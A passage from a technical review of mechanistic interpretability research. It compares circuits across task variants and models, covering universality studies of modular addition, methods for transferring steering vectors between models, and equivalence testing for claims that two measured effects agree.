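Transfer between bands shows that the circuits have similar effects on the output. There is also some evidence that they use the same intermediate variables. The known copying mechanism uses one set of heads to attend to the previous token and another to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Both sets were concentrated among the edges common to all conditions. In the 1-billion-parameter model, every head classed as performing the copying step was among those edges.

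Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from a prompt in another band. In all models except the smallest, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time. The success rate for swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. They take this as causal evidence that the internal states are interchangeable. However, they report the result for the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. Replacing the whole state there copies the other prompt's answer almost regardless of how the model computed it. The result is more informative for the two largest models, where the best layer was two layers before the last, but swapping only one variable in the middle layers would be a better test.

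The one real effect of word frequency they found was on timing. When they decoded the residual stream at each layer, the model settled on its final prediction about 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61–72% for common ones. The steps may still occur in the same order.

To check that their method can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word or answer from a table memorized in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLPs damaged only the memorized answers, so the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

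In these six models, circuits for the same rule had a similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The method can therefore detect a clear separation between attention heads and MLPs. It might still miss two mechanisms that use the same heads in different ways. It also treats an edge as one unit across all token positions, so it could not detect a difference in the positions at which the same edge acts.

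Repeating the experiment with another task gave a similar result. The models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject of varying frequency while ignoring a nearer noun. Circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, and the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy. But the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits transferred better from common words to rare ones.

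### What a faithfulness score measures

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour. The score depends on what the researcher keeps and what replaces the rest. Suppose a head sends its output to 40 later components and the search selected only one of these connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps that connection and ablates the other 39, while source-level evaluation keeps all 40 because the head belongs to the circuit.

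For the edges common to all five conditions, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%. The 97% figure shows that the source components are almost sufficient if they can send their output anywhere, but not that these edges alone are. Earlier studies that compared circuits by their heads mostly tested this weaker claim about components.

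The ablation method matters just as much. The table compares resample, mean and zero ablation of the edges outside the circuit. It shows how much accuracy a circuit gains over the edges common to all conditions, first on its own band and then on the others:

| Pythia model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.401 / 0.386 | 0.127 / 0.127 |
| 410 million | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.361 / 0.293 | 0.001 / 0.002 |
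| 1 billion | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.427 / 0.358 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.141 / 0.093 | 0.004 / 0.003 |

With resample ablation, circuits have a small advantage on their own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the ablation method, because it disappears with zero ablation. Their evidence comes only from the model with 160 million parameters, since zero ablation leaves the larger models with almost no accuracy to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage is two to four times as large in the three larger models, although it is not statistically significant. These results do not rule out a small real specialization.

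They also cite a 2024 study by Miller and others, which found that faithfulness scores are sensitive to details of the ablation and that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs. A faithfulness score should therefore be reported with the ablation method, the level of evaluation and the spread across inputs.

### Variants of a task that do not share a circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied four tasks in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model could not do. For each task they wrote variants that differ in complexity, wording or subject matter, such as sentences with two names or three. To find a circuit for each variant, they used EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, and kept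 the top 5% of edges. Ablating every edge in the full model changes its average logit difference, and their faithfulness score is the share of that change that the circuit recovers. This score has the same form as the normalised effect of a patch.

A circuit transfers to another variant if it does as well there as that variant's own circuit, apart from sampling noise. The table gives the number of pairs of variants for all models together:

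| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient (John and Mary) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Name the object in a given box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continue a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. In one variant, the prompt to Qwen lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks about the first box. The circuit for this variant had a faithfulness of 0.93, but only 0.27 when the prompt asked about the eighth box.

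The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the best evidence for different mechanisms. The 86 pairs with transfer in only one direction are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues note that one mechanism may include the other or that the two may only partly overlap. For example, a model might add three numbers by repeating the steps it uses to add two. The circuit for three numbers would then also work for two, but the circuit for two would not work for three.

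Their results also confirm that overlap is a poor guide to function. The median similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the seven that did not transfer in either direction.

A circuit with a high faithfulness score can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama using a dataset that was half addition and half questions about boxes, and the search joined two circuits together. This mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, the same as the circuit found with addition alone, and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.60 for the circuit found with boxes alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% occurred in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 55% only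 in the box circuit.

To avoid this, they propose grouping the examples before searching for a circuit. Their method estimates how important every edge is for each example and groups examples with similar patterns. It completely separated examples of different tasks and mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs without transfer. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits each worked on a different variant, while random grouping produced such a split in two. For the other pairs, the method did not consistently do better than random grouping, so it finds only the clearest differences.

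### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies asked similar questions but differed in almost every choice that affects the answer:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Rai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | How common the words are | Complexity, wording, position or subject matter |
| Search method | Remove edges one at a time | Rank edges by estimated effect |
| Circuit size | About 3–31% of edges, depending on the model | 5% of edges |
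| Score | Share of right answers | Logit difference relative to the full model |
| Evidence of transfer | Accuracy on other bands close to that on a circuit's own | No loss larger than sampling noise |

The results agree where the tasks are most alike. Continuing a repeated sequence is a form of copying, and all nine pairs for that task transferred in both directions. Changing the words in a copying task does not change what the model has to do, but asking about the eighth box instead of the first might change it, because a model could find an object by its position in the list or by the letter on its box.

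The search method probably explains less of the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their comparison with EAP-IG and found an advantage of at most 4.6 percentage points for a circuit's own band. But in models with at least 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits as small as those from ACDC recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy. A circuit that omits necessary edges could fail on a new variant even if the model uses the same mechanism for both variants, so missing edges may explain some of the failures that Rai and colleagues report.

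The criterion for transfer matters more. Rai and colleagues count any loss beyond sampling noise as a failure, so a slight drop in faithfulness counts the same as a drop from 0.93 to 0.27. By that standard, the drop to 71.7% on rarer words in the largest Pythia model would probably count as one-way transfer, although Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the circuits as interchangeable. The 43 of 136 pairs therefore do not contradict the Pythia results, and they do not show that the other 93 pairs involve different algorithms. To test whether the algorithms differ, a researcher could learn a subspace for one variable, such as the position of the box, on one variant and swap it on another.

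### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scores every edge instead of choosing which edges to keep. An edge's score is the average change in the model's performance when he ablates that edge alone. He then ranks the edges for two subtasks and calculates the correlation between the rankings. For example, if three edges score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on one subtask and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 on another, the two weaker edges swap places and the rank correlation is 0.5 instead of 1.

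He applied this to addition in Gemma-2 2B, with one to eight digits in each number, which gives 64 subtasks. The number of circuits for addition depends on how high the correlation between subtasks must be for them to count as having the same circuit. With a threshold of 0.6, the subtasks form about five groups, such as sums in which the first number is longer and sums in which the second is. With a threshold of 0.4 there is only one group, and as the threshold approaches 1, every subtask has its own circuit.

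The groups do correspond to differences in performance. Exchanging the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the order of the numbers does not affect their sum. Sun found a similar weakness in the language model phi-1.5. Parentheses cannot change the value of an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, but the model's circuit scores changed when he added them, and its performance fell by 40%. Stability is desirable only when the subtasks call for the same procedure. If an expression also contains "and", for example, parentheses can change the answer, so a change of circuit may be appropriate.

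Sun acknowledges that the measure does not account for whether two different circuits carry out the same algorithm. He considers this an advantage, because a model with duplicate mechanisms takes longer to describe, and theory suggests that models with shorter descriptions generalize better. The copying circuits in Pythia give reason to doubt this, since they varied widely between searches without losing accuracy. His scores do not depend on which of two interchangeable edges a search keeps, but both edges can rank low because ablating either one alone may have little effect. Rank correlation also gives the order of thousands of negligible edges as much weight as the order of the few important ones. Comparing two samples of the same subtask would show how much of the instability is noise.

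## Comparing mechanisms across models

Researchers who find a mechanism in one network usually want to know whether other networks have it too. But a claim about "layer 3, head 1" of one model implies nothing about the head with that label in another, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary and training from a different random start may produce the same function in any of them. In a model with more layers, layer 3 is also a smaller fraction of the way through the computation. A claim can be tested on a second model only if it describes something that both models could have.

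### What can correspond

Trott takes his five kinds of correspondence from neurophysiology, where researchers group cells by their genes, function, timing and connections, even though individual nervous systems differ. For attention heads that focus on the previous token, the claims could be:

| Correspondence | What a claim about two models could be |
|---|---|
| Function | Both have a head that attends to the previous token |
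| Position | In both, this head is about halfway through the layers |
| Development | In both, it appears after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relations | In both, it supplies information to a head that copies earlier text |
| Configuration | In both, its weights lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights |

He considers function the only correspondence that two mechanisms must have to count as the same. Other correspondences can strengthen the case that they are the same or show where the models differ.

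His own experiment measured timing and position. For each head h and each sentence of n tokens, he calculated the average attention to the previous token:

R(h) = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1)

A(i, i − 1) is the share of the head's attention at token i that goes to the token before it. The head's score is the mean of these shares, so a four-token sentence with shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 gives a score of 0.8. The study used ten English stories and followed the highest-scoring head across 16 training checkpoints of each Pythia model.

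One curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variance across all sizes and random seeds. The average correlation between two models' trajectories was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores. The heads' position was less regular. In the smallest model (14 million parameters), they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

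The high correlations are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they look. Each trajectory starts low and rises at around the same step, so any two of them will be strongly correlated. Trott also cites research in which several other specialized circuits begin to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens, so timing alone can't distinguish one kind of circuit from another. He measured attention patterns without intervening, and a head can attend to the previous token without affecting the output, so the experiment doesn't establish whether these heads have the same causal role, the correspondence he considers necessary.

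### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chris Olah and others defended it in 2020 with examples from image models, many of which have curve detectors in their early layers. They wrote that if the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, and that if the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models.

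In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish strong and weak universality. Strong universality holds that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality holds that the same principles apply to all these models, but each model implements them in a partly arbitrary way. Researchers have tested both versions mainly on small mathematical tasks, for which they can write down the possible algorithms exactly. Later work has revised the conclusions from these tests several times.

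### Two algorithms for modular addition

Modular addition works like a clock face. With 12 hours, 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and others analyzed a small transformer trained on sums of this kind and described a procedure now called the Clock algorithm:

1. The network represents each number as a point on a circle. With 12 numbers, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees.
2. It adds the angles, which gives 390 degrees, or 30 degrees after a full turn. This requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which the network can do with attention.
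3. It gives the highest logit to the number at that angle, which is 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks could solve the same task differently. Their Pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but needs no multiplication:

1. The network averages the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is inside the circle, at an angle of 15 degrees.
2. It finds the line through the centre on which the midpoint lies, and chooses the number at twice that line's angle. Twice 15 is 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1.

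The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1. Their midpoint is at 195 degrees, on the other side of the centre but on the same line, and doubling 195 gives 390, which is the same angle as 30. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

The algorithms produce different logits for a candidate answer c:

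Clock: Q(a, b, c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: Q(a, b, c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle. The Clock algorithm gives the right answer a logit of 1 for every pair. The Pizza algorithm gives it a logit of 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are further apart on the circle than 6 and 7.

Zhong and colleagues used these differences to classify networks trained on addition modulo 59. Their two main examples were an ordinary one-layer transformer and a network with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight. They measured how similar the effects of small changes to the two input embeddings were. They also measured distance irrelevance, which is how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs of numbers the same distance apart, relative to its variation over all pairs. Distance irrelevance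 is low if the distance between the numbers largely determines the logit.

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two inputs' gradients | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Algorithm inferred | Pizza | Clock |

With only one circle kept in the embeddings of the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's logits and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. Numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another, so combining several circles can correct the errors from each.

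Networks trained with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention switched from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention increased across training runs. Wider networks switched at a higher share. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the strict criterion for circular embeddings, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers.

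### Whether the two algorithms are really different

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. They compare this to a graph-search method that programmers can implement with a queue or a linked list.

The networks' algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem. To find 10 + 3 modulo 12, it is enough to know the sum's remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Both are 1, and 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders. A prime number such as 59 can't be split this way, so the networks use an approximation. Each group of neurons arranges the numbers around a circle in its own order and responds to a range of neighbouring answers. Few wrong answers are close to the right one on every circle,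 although many are close to it on a single circle.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus, if each circle adds a cosine to the logits. For addition modulo 59, their formula gives five randomly chosen circles, which have at least a 90% chance of making the right answer's logit exceed every other logit by more than a tenth of its own value. For addition modulo 590, the formula gives seven. The number of circles also grew roughly logarithmically in the networks they trained, except in one-layer MLPs without learned embeddings, which use every available circle.

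The same group went further in a second paper. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, grouped the neurons that use the same circle and examined the shape of their combined activations before the ReLU. They model each neuron as:

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ and ψ are equal within each neuron, the group's activations form a disc, like the midpoints in the Pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ are independent, the activations form a torus, which needs four dimensions. The Clock algorithm needs a different shape, a circle on which each point represents a sum.

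Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one supposedly using the Clock algorithm and the other the Pizza algorithm. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the activations formed a disc. The neurons of the supposed Clock network were also most active when the two inputs were close together, which had been considered a sign of the Pizza algorithm. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

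This is good evidence that the first-layer activations of the two networks have the same shape. Their gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the embeddings, still differ. A claim about the shape of the activations therefore applies to both networks, but a claim about those responses may not. The shape also differed when an MLP received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its activations formed a torus, which the paper treats as part of the same family because a disc is a projection of a torus. Whether the networks share a mechanism depends on how detailed the claim is.

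### Rival mechanisms for group multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues studied a more general task, in which the network has to combine two elements of a mathematical group. Their main example was the 120 ways to reorder five items. Carrying out one reordering after another is the same as carrying out a single third one, which the network has to name. They proposed the following algorithm:

1. The network turns the reorderings a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
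2. It multiplies them, and the product is the matrix of the combined reordering, ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that reverses c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, called the trace, is largest when c is the same reordering as ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock's logit. The Clock is therefore a special case of this algorithm.

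A representation is a way to turn reorderings into matrices. The network in the main example used two, one that replaces each reordering with 1 or −1 and one that uses four-by-four matrices. Together, they explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits reduced the test loss by 70%. When Chughtai and colleagues repeated the training with other seeds, the networks used different representations and learned them in a different order. They took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

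*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) found another mechanism in the same kind of network, based on cosets. One coset is the set of 24 reorderings of five items that move the first item to fifth place. Suppose the network combines two reorderings, b followed by a, where b moves the first item to place p and a moves the item in place q to fifth place. If a neuron receives p from its input for b and −q from its input for a, these sum to zero only if the combined reordering moves the first item to fifth place. Several such neurons can together identify the complete result without multiplying any matrices.

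Some of the original evidence fits both mechanisms. The position to which a reordering moves one item is a linear function of the entries in the four-by-four matrix that represents the reordering, plus a constant. Both mechanisms therefore predict embeddings made up of that representation. The researchers who proposed the coset mechanism had also noticed that the network's activations were concentrated on a few representations, but they became confident that they understood the network only after causal experiments.

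The coset explanation may not be complete either. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) points out that it guarantees perfect accuracy only under several additional conditions, and that the original study did not examine how far these conditions hold. McCracken and colleagues regard cosets as a special case of the ranges of neighbouring answers in their algorithm. They conjecture a common mechanism for all groups, but their proofs cover only modular addition.

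### Comparing models without interpreting them first

These disputes took years of manual work on very small networks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm before anyone has worked out what it is. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can examine every possible network, so they create a sample:

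1. The researcher identifies components of each model that do not affect the task.
2. Changing only those components produces variants of each model, which should still use its original algorithm.
3. The researcher runs the variants on the same inputs and measures the distance between their activations. This distance is the error that remains when a linear function predicts one set of activations from the other, in both directions.
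4. For each model, the researcher checks whether two of its variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of the other model.
5. After n rounds of two comparisons each, s is the number of comparisons in which the variants of the same model were at least as close.

The final score is called congruity:

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models use the same algorithm, their variants should be hard to tell apart. Variants of the same model would then be closer only about half the time, so s would be about n and congruity would be near 1. If they are always closer, s is 2n and congruity is 0. If they are closer in 14 of the 20 comparisons from 10 rounds, n is 10, s is 14 and congruity is 0.6.

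Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms. Four sort the list and then check it, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate, and the other two look for duplicates. One of those two replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, so (3, 1, 2) becomes (2, 0, 1), but (1, 2, 2) becomes (0, 1, 1), where the repeated 1 reveals the duplicate.

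Six algorithms were translated into transformers, and 100 variants of each were trained, with two to six layers and two to eight attention heads per layer. The training rewarded the variants for responding to interventions as the original algorithm would. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high for models with the same algorithm and low for models with different ones. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between these and the two counting algorithms. The 0.43 is an average over the whole block of sorting comparisons, so it may include each algorithm's comparison with itself. If so, the average between different sorting algorithms is lower. The result is still encouraging because the method grouped networks of very different sizes by how they worked.

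Sun and Toneva then applied it to sentences like the one about John and Mary. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 Small and Medium use the same circuit for this task, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. For each model, they made ten variants by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with the same heads' outputs on a sentence with the names swapped. Using 200 sentences, they found average congruities of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs from different families scored higher than expected: the 160-million-parameter Pythia with GPT-2 Medium, and the 410-million-parameter Pythia with GPT-2 Small.

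### What congruity can miss

The score of 0.13 agrees with the earlier circuit studies, but differences between the circuits may not be the cause. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and architecture, and either difference could make their activations harder to translate linearly. The results from networks with known algorithms reduce the concern about architecture, since those networks also varied in size and shape, but they provide less evidence about training data. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to solve in the same way, such as copying a repeated sequence. If congruity between the families is also low on that task, the 0.13 is not evidence of different algorithms.

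Two models can also have similar activations that differ in their causal effects. The researcher uses interventions to choose which components to change, but the final comparison involves only activations. A linear function may predict one model's activations from another's because both models represent the names and objects in the sentence, whether or not they use this information to choose the answer. To test the claim causally, a researcher could find a subspace for the position of the repeated name in each model and check whether swapping it has the same effect on both.

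The score depends on how much the variants differ. Suppose that any variant of model A is at a distance of 0.3 from any variant of model B:

| Distance between variants of A | Distance between variants of B | Congruity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

In the first row, variants of the same model are always closer to each other than to variants of the other model. This would happen even if A and B were two training runs with the same algorithm, as long as the changed components had little effect on the activations. In the second row, the variants of A form a tight cluster and those of B are scattered around it. Variants of A are therefore always closer to each other than to variants of B, but variants of B are never closer to each other than to variants of A. As a result, s equals n and congruity is 1, even though the models are easy to tell apart. Reporting the results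 for each model separately would expose this problem.

Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of changes determines the level of detail at which they compare algorithms. They also prove that a comparison needs some such level, because if a researcher may describe a whole network as a single step from input to output, any two networks with the same outputs have the same interpretation.

A related objection is that the method requires a known circuit, which researchers often lack. Sun and Toneva reply that they need only a set of unimportant components, not the smallest possible circuit, and that patching can find such a set with little compute. This makes the method easier to use, but a backup head can seem unimportant if researchers test heads one at a time. In the experiment with names, Sun and Toneva reduced this risk by using circuits that others had already studied in detail.

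### Moving an intervention from one model to another

A more direct test is to take an intervention that works in one model, translate it into another model's activations, and measure its effect there. Most attempts have used steering vectors.

An early example is *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), which learned a matrix W on GPT-2 Large and transferred it to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters. The matrix adds a term cᵀWe to the logit of each word, where c is the model's vector for the context and e is the word's embedding. If a linear map H turns the second model's embeddings into those of the first, the transferred matrix is HᵀWH. The derivation applies H to both c and e, which is exact only if H preserves inner products. Otherwise, context vectors and embeddings transform differently, as displacements and probes do in the discussion of coordinates.

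*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also relied on the vectors that represent a model's vocabulary. It transferred steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, and between GPT-2 models of different sizes. In most cases, the transferred vectors followed similar trends to the originals. However, a map fitted to the unembedding can succeed even if the models share no mechanism in earlier layers. If a vector directly raises the logits of certain words in one model, the transferred vector will tend to raise the logits of the same words in the other. Calculating this direct effect would show how much of the result it explains.

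Other studies fit the map to activations from the middle of the network. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) runs a small and a large model on the same texts and learns an affine map with a matrix A and a shift p. It then translates a steering vector v as Av + p. But a steering vector is the difference between two activations, so p should cancel and leave only Av, as the shift did for the landmark displacement. Adding p changes the large model's activations by the same extra amount for every steering vector. If p is not close to zero, steering with p alone is an essential control.

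*PRISM* (October 2026) applied the approach to language models that call external tools, again moving directions from a smaller model to a larger one of the same family. It reduces both models' activations to their main directions of variation, fits a linear map between them and translates the result back into the larger model's activations. The map is fitted only on harmless inputs, a sensible precaution that prevents it from learning the unwanted behaviour from examples. The drawback is that activations on harmless inputs may vary little along the direction of interest. If only 30% of a vector's squared length lies in the directions kept, the vector loses nearly half its length before the map is applied.

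To interpret a successful transfer, researchers have to compare its effect with the effects of a vector found in the receiving model and a random vector sent through the same map. Suppose the receiving model calls a tool on 20% of prompts. Its own steering vector raises this to 80%, the transferred vector to 65%, and the mapped random vector to 35%. The transferred vector seems to achieve 45/60, or 75%, of the increase produced by the model's own vector. Measured from the random vector's 35% instead of the original 20%, its share is 30/45, or 67%. Fitting another map to mismatched texts would test whether the transfer depends on the texts corresponding.

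Researchers could transfer a patch in the same way. They would subtract the first model's activation for the Willis Tower from its activation for the Eiffel Tower, multiply the difference by A, and add the result to the second model's activation for the Willis Tower. If the answer changes from Chicago to Paris, the second model responds to the translated difference as the first model does to the original. This is causal evidence about how later layers use the identity of the landmark, or at least of its city. It does not show that the two models compute that information in the same way, because the patch supplies it directly.

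### Shared training data

Almost all these transfers were between models of the same family, which often learn from the same or similar text. A pattern in that text could cause every model in the family to develop the same mechanism, while a model trained on different text might solve the task another way. Trott's results have the same limitation. All his Pythia models had the same training data, so the results support a claim about models trained on that data, but not yet about language models in general.

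Suppose two models agree with probability 0.9 if a mechanism is universal. If it instead depends on the training data, they agree with probability 0.8 when they share the data and 0.2 when they do not. Starting from even odds, agreement raises the probability of universality to only 0.53 if the models share training data, but to 0.82 if they do not. If twenty more models trained on the same text from different seeds also agreed, this would show that the random initialization does not matter, but not whether the mechanism is universal or depends on the data.

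Comparing models from different families is therefore more informative, though it may not remove the problem. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models were 52% to 82% similar in structure. The paper suggests that families trained on similar data may share some patterns of computation, but that a much wider range of models and tasks would have to be tested before calling these patterns universal. Even the more cautious conclusion can't be judged without a baseline, such as the similarity between circuits for unrelated tasks. Structural similarity also poorly predicted whether circuits could replace one another within a single model.

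Some properties may carry over between models while others do not. *What, Where, and How* (2026) criticizes earlier research for usually treating universality as one yes-or-no question. It studied how much models of computer code share circuits between programming languages. The ranking of languages by amount of sharing was similar across models, but the amounts were not.

Ideally, researchers would test whether a mechanism depends on the training data by training the same architecture on different text and repeating the same interventions. Few public models allow this comparison. Developers choose which models to train and release for research or commercial reasons, so the available models are not a representative sample of possible models. Trott recommends Pythia and OLMo 2 for studying how mechanisms vary between training runs. For most other models, a researcher who finds the same mechanism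 in two of them has to consider how much training text the two share.

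## Deciding whether two measured effects agree

Comparing layers, units or models produces two measured effects, which are almost never exactly equal. Suppose restoring an MLP output recovers 0.62 of the logit difference in one model and 0.55 in another. Each figure is an average over a limited set of prompts, so it has a standard error, which is how much it would typically vary between sets of prompts. If the standard errors are 0.04 and 0.05, the difference of 0.07 has a standard error of √(0.04² + 0.05²), or 0.064.

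If the true effects were equal, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 27% of the time, so it is not statistically significant. But the effects may still differ. A true difference of 0.14 would fit the data as well as a true difference of 0, because the observed difference, 0.07, is halfway between them. If researchers treated every non-significant difference as agreement, they would find agreement most easily by testing very few prompts.

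Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of which relied on a non-significant result. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance*, part of an online guide to evaluating interpretability claims, has the same flaw, because it counts a measure as stable across prompt templates if a test for differences gives p > 0.05.

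### Equivalence testing

No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but a test can show that it is small. The researcher first fixes a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. One test then tries to rule out a true difference of −δ or lower, and a second test tries to rule out +δ or higher. The effects count as equivalent if both tests succeed at the 5% level. With a large sample, this is the same as checking whether the following 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ:

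difference ± 1.645 × standard error

In the example, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.18. The second row of the table shows what happens if more prompts reduce both standard errors to 0.02:

| Standard errors | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.15? | Equivalent within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.18 | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.12 | Yes | Yes | Not shown |

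The first result is undetermined, because the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. In the second, the effects differ significantly and are equivalent within 0.15. These findings are compatible, because a difference can be real and still too small to matter.

The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. If a researcher patches two layers on the same prompts, the errors are usually correlated, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.04² + 0.05² − 2r × 0.04 × 0.05), where r is the correlation. If r is 0.8, the standard error falls from 0.064 to 0.03, and the 90% interval becomes 0.02 to 0.12 without any additional prompts.

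### Choosing the margin

The researcher must choose the margin before seeing the result, because any interval fits inside a wide enough margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would satisfy, but calls these figures exclusion bounds and does not claim equivalence. In the table above, the bounds would be 0.18 and 0.12.

In medicine, the margin can be based on the smallest change that patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100 mm scale for back pain, on which patients start to say they feel slightly better after a change of 9 mm. Normalised effects have no such standard, but controls can be used to set the margin instead. *Making two action heads agree* (2026), which studies networks that choose actions, uses a margin of 2%. In controls whose true effect had to be zero, the measured effect was at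 most 1.44% after allowing for error, while the weakest real mechanism had an effect of 5.93%.

A negative control can also show that a margin is too wide. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language model designs by their prediction loss. Five pairs were equivalent within a margin of 0.02, and all ten within 0.03 and 0.05. The negative control, a design that was supposed to differ from the others, had a 90% interval of −0.041 to −0.025. That interval excludes zero but lies entirely within ±0.05, so the control would also have counted as equivalent at the widest margin.

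### Power and the number of runs

The first test in the example could never have shown equivalence within 0.10. Its interval extends 0.105 on either side of the measured difference, so it would not fit inside the margin even if the two measured effects were identical. With standard errors of 0.02, the test's power, or chance of showing equivalence, is about 94% if the true effects are equal and 55% if they differ by 0.05.

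Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found the same problem in an earlier comparison of two training methods. The methods' average scores were within 0.006 of each other and the margin was 0.01, but there were only two training runs per method. Knopov and Shvai estimate that this design had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. Their approximate formula for the number of runs per group, if the true effects are equal, is:

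n ≥ 2kτ²/δ²

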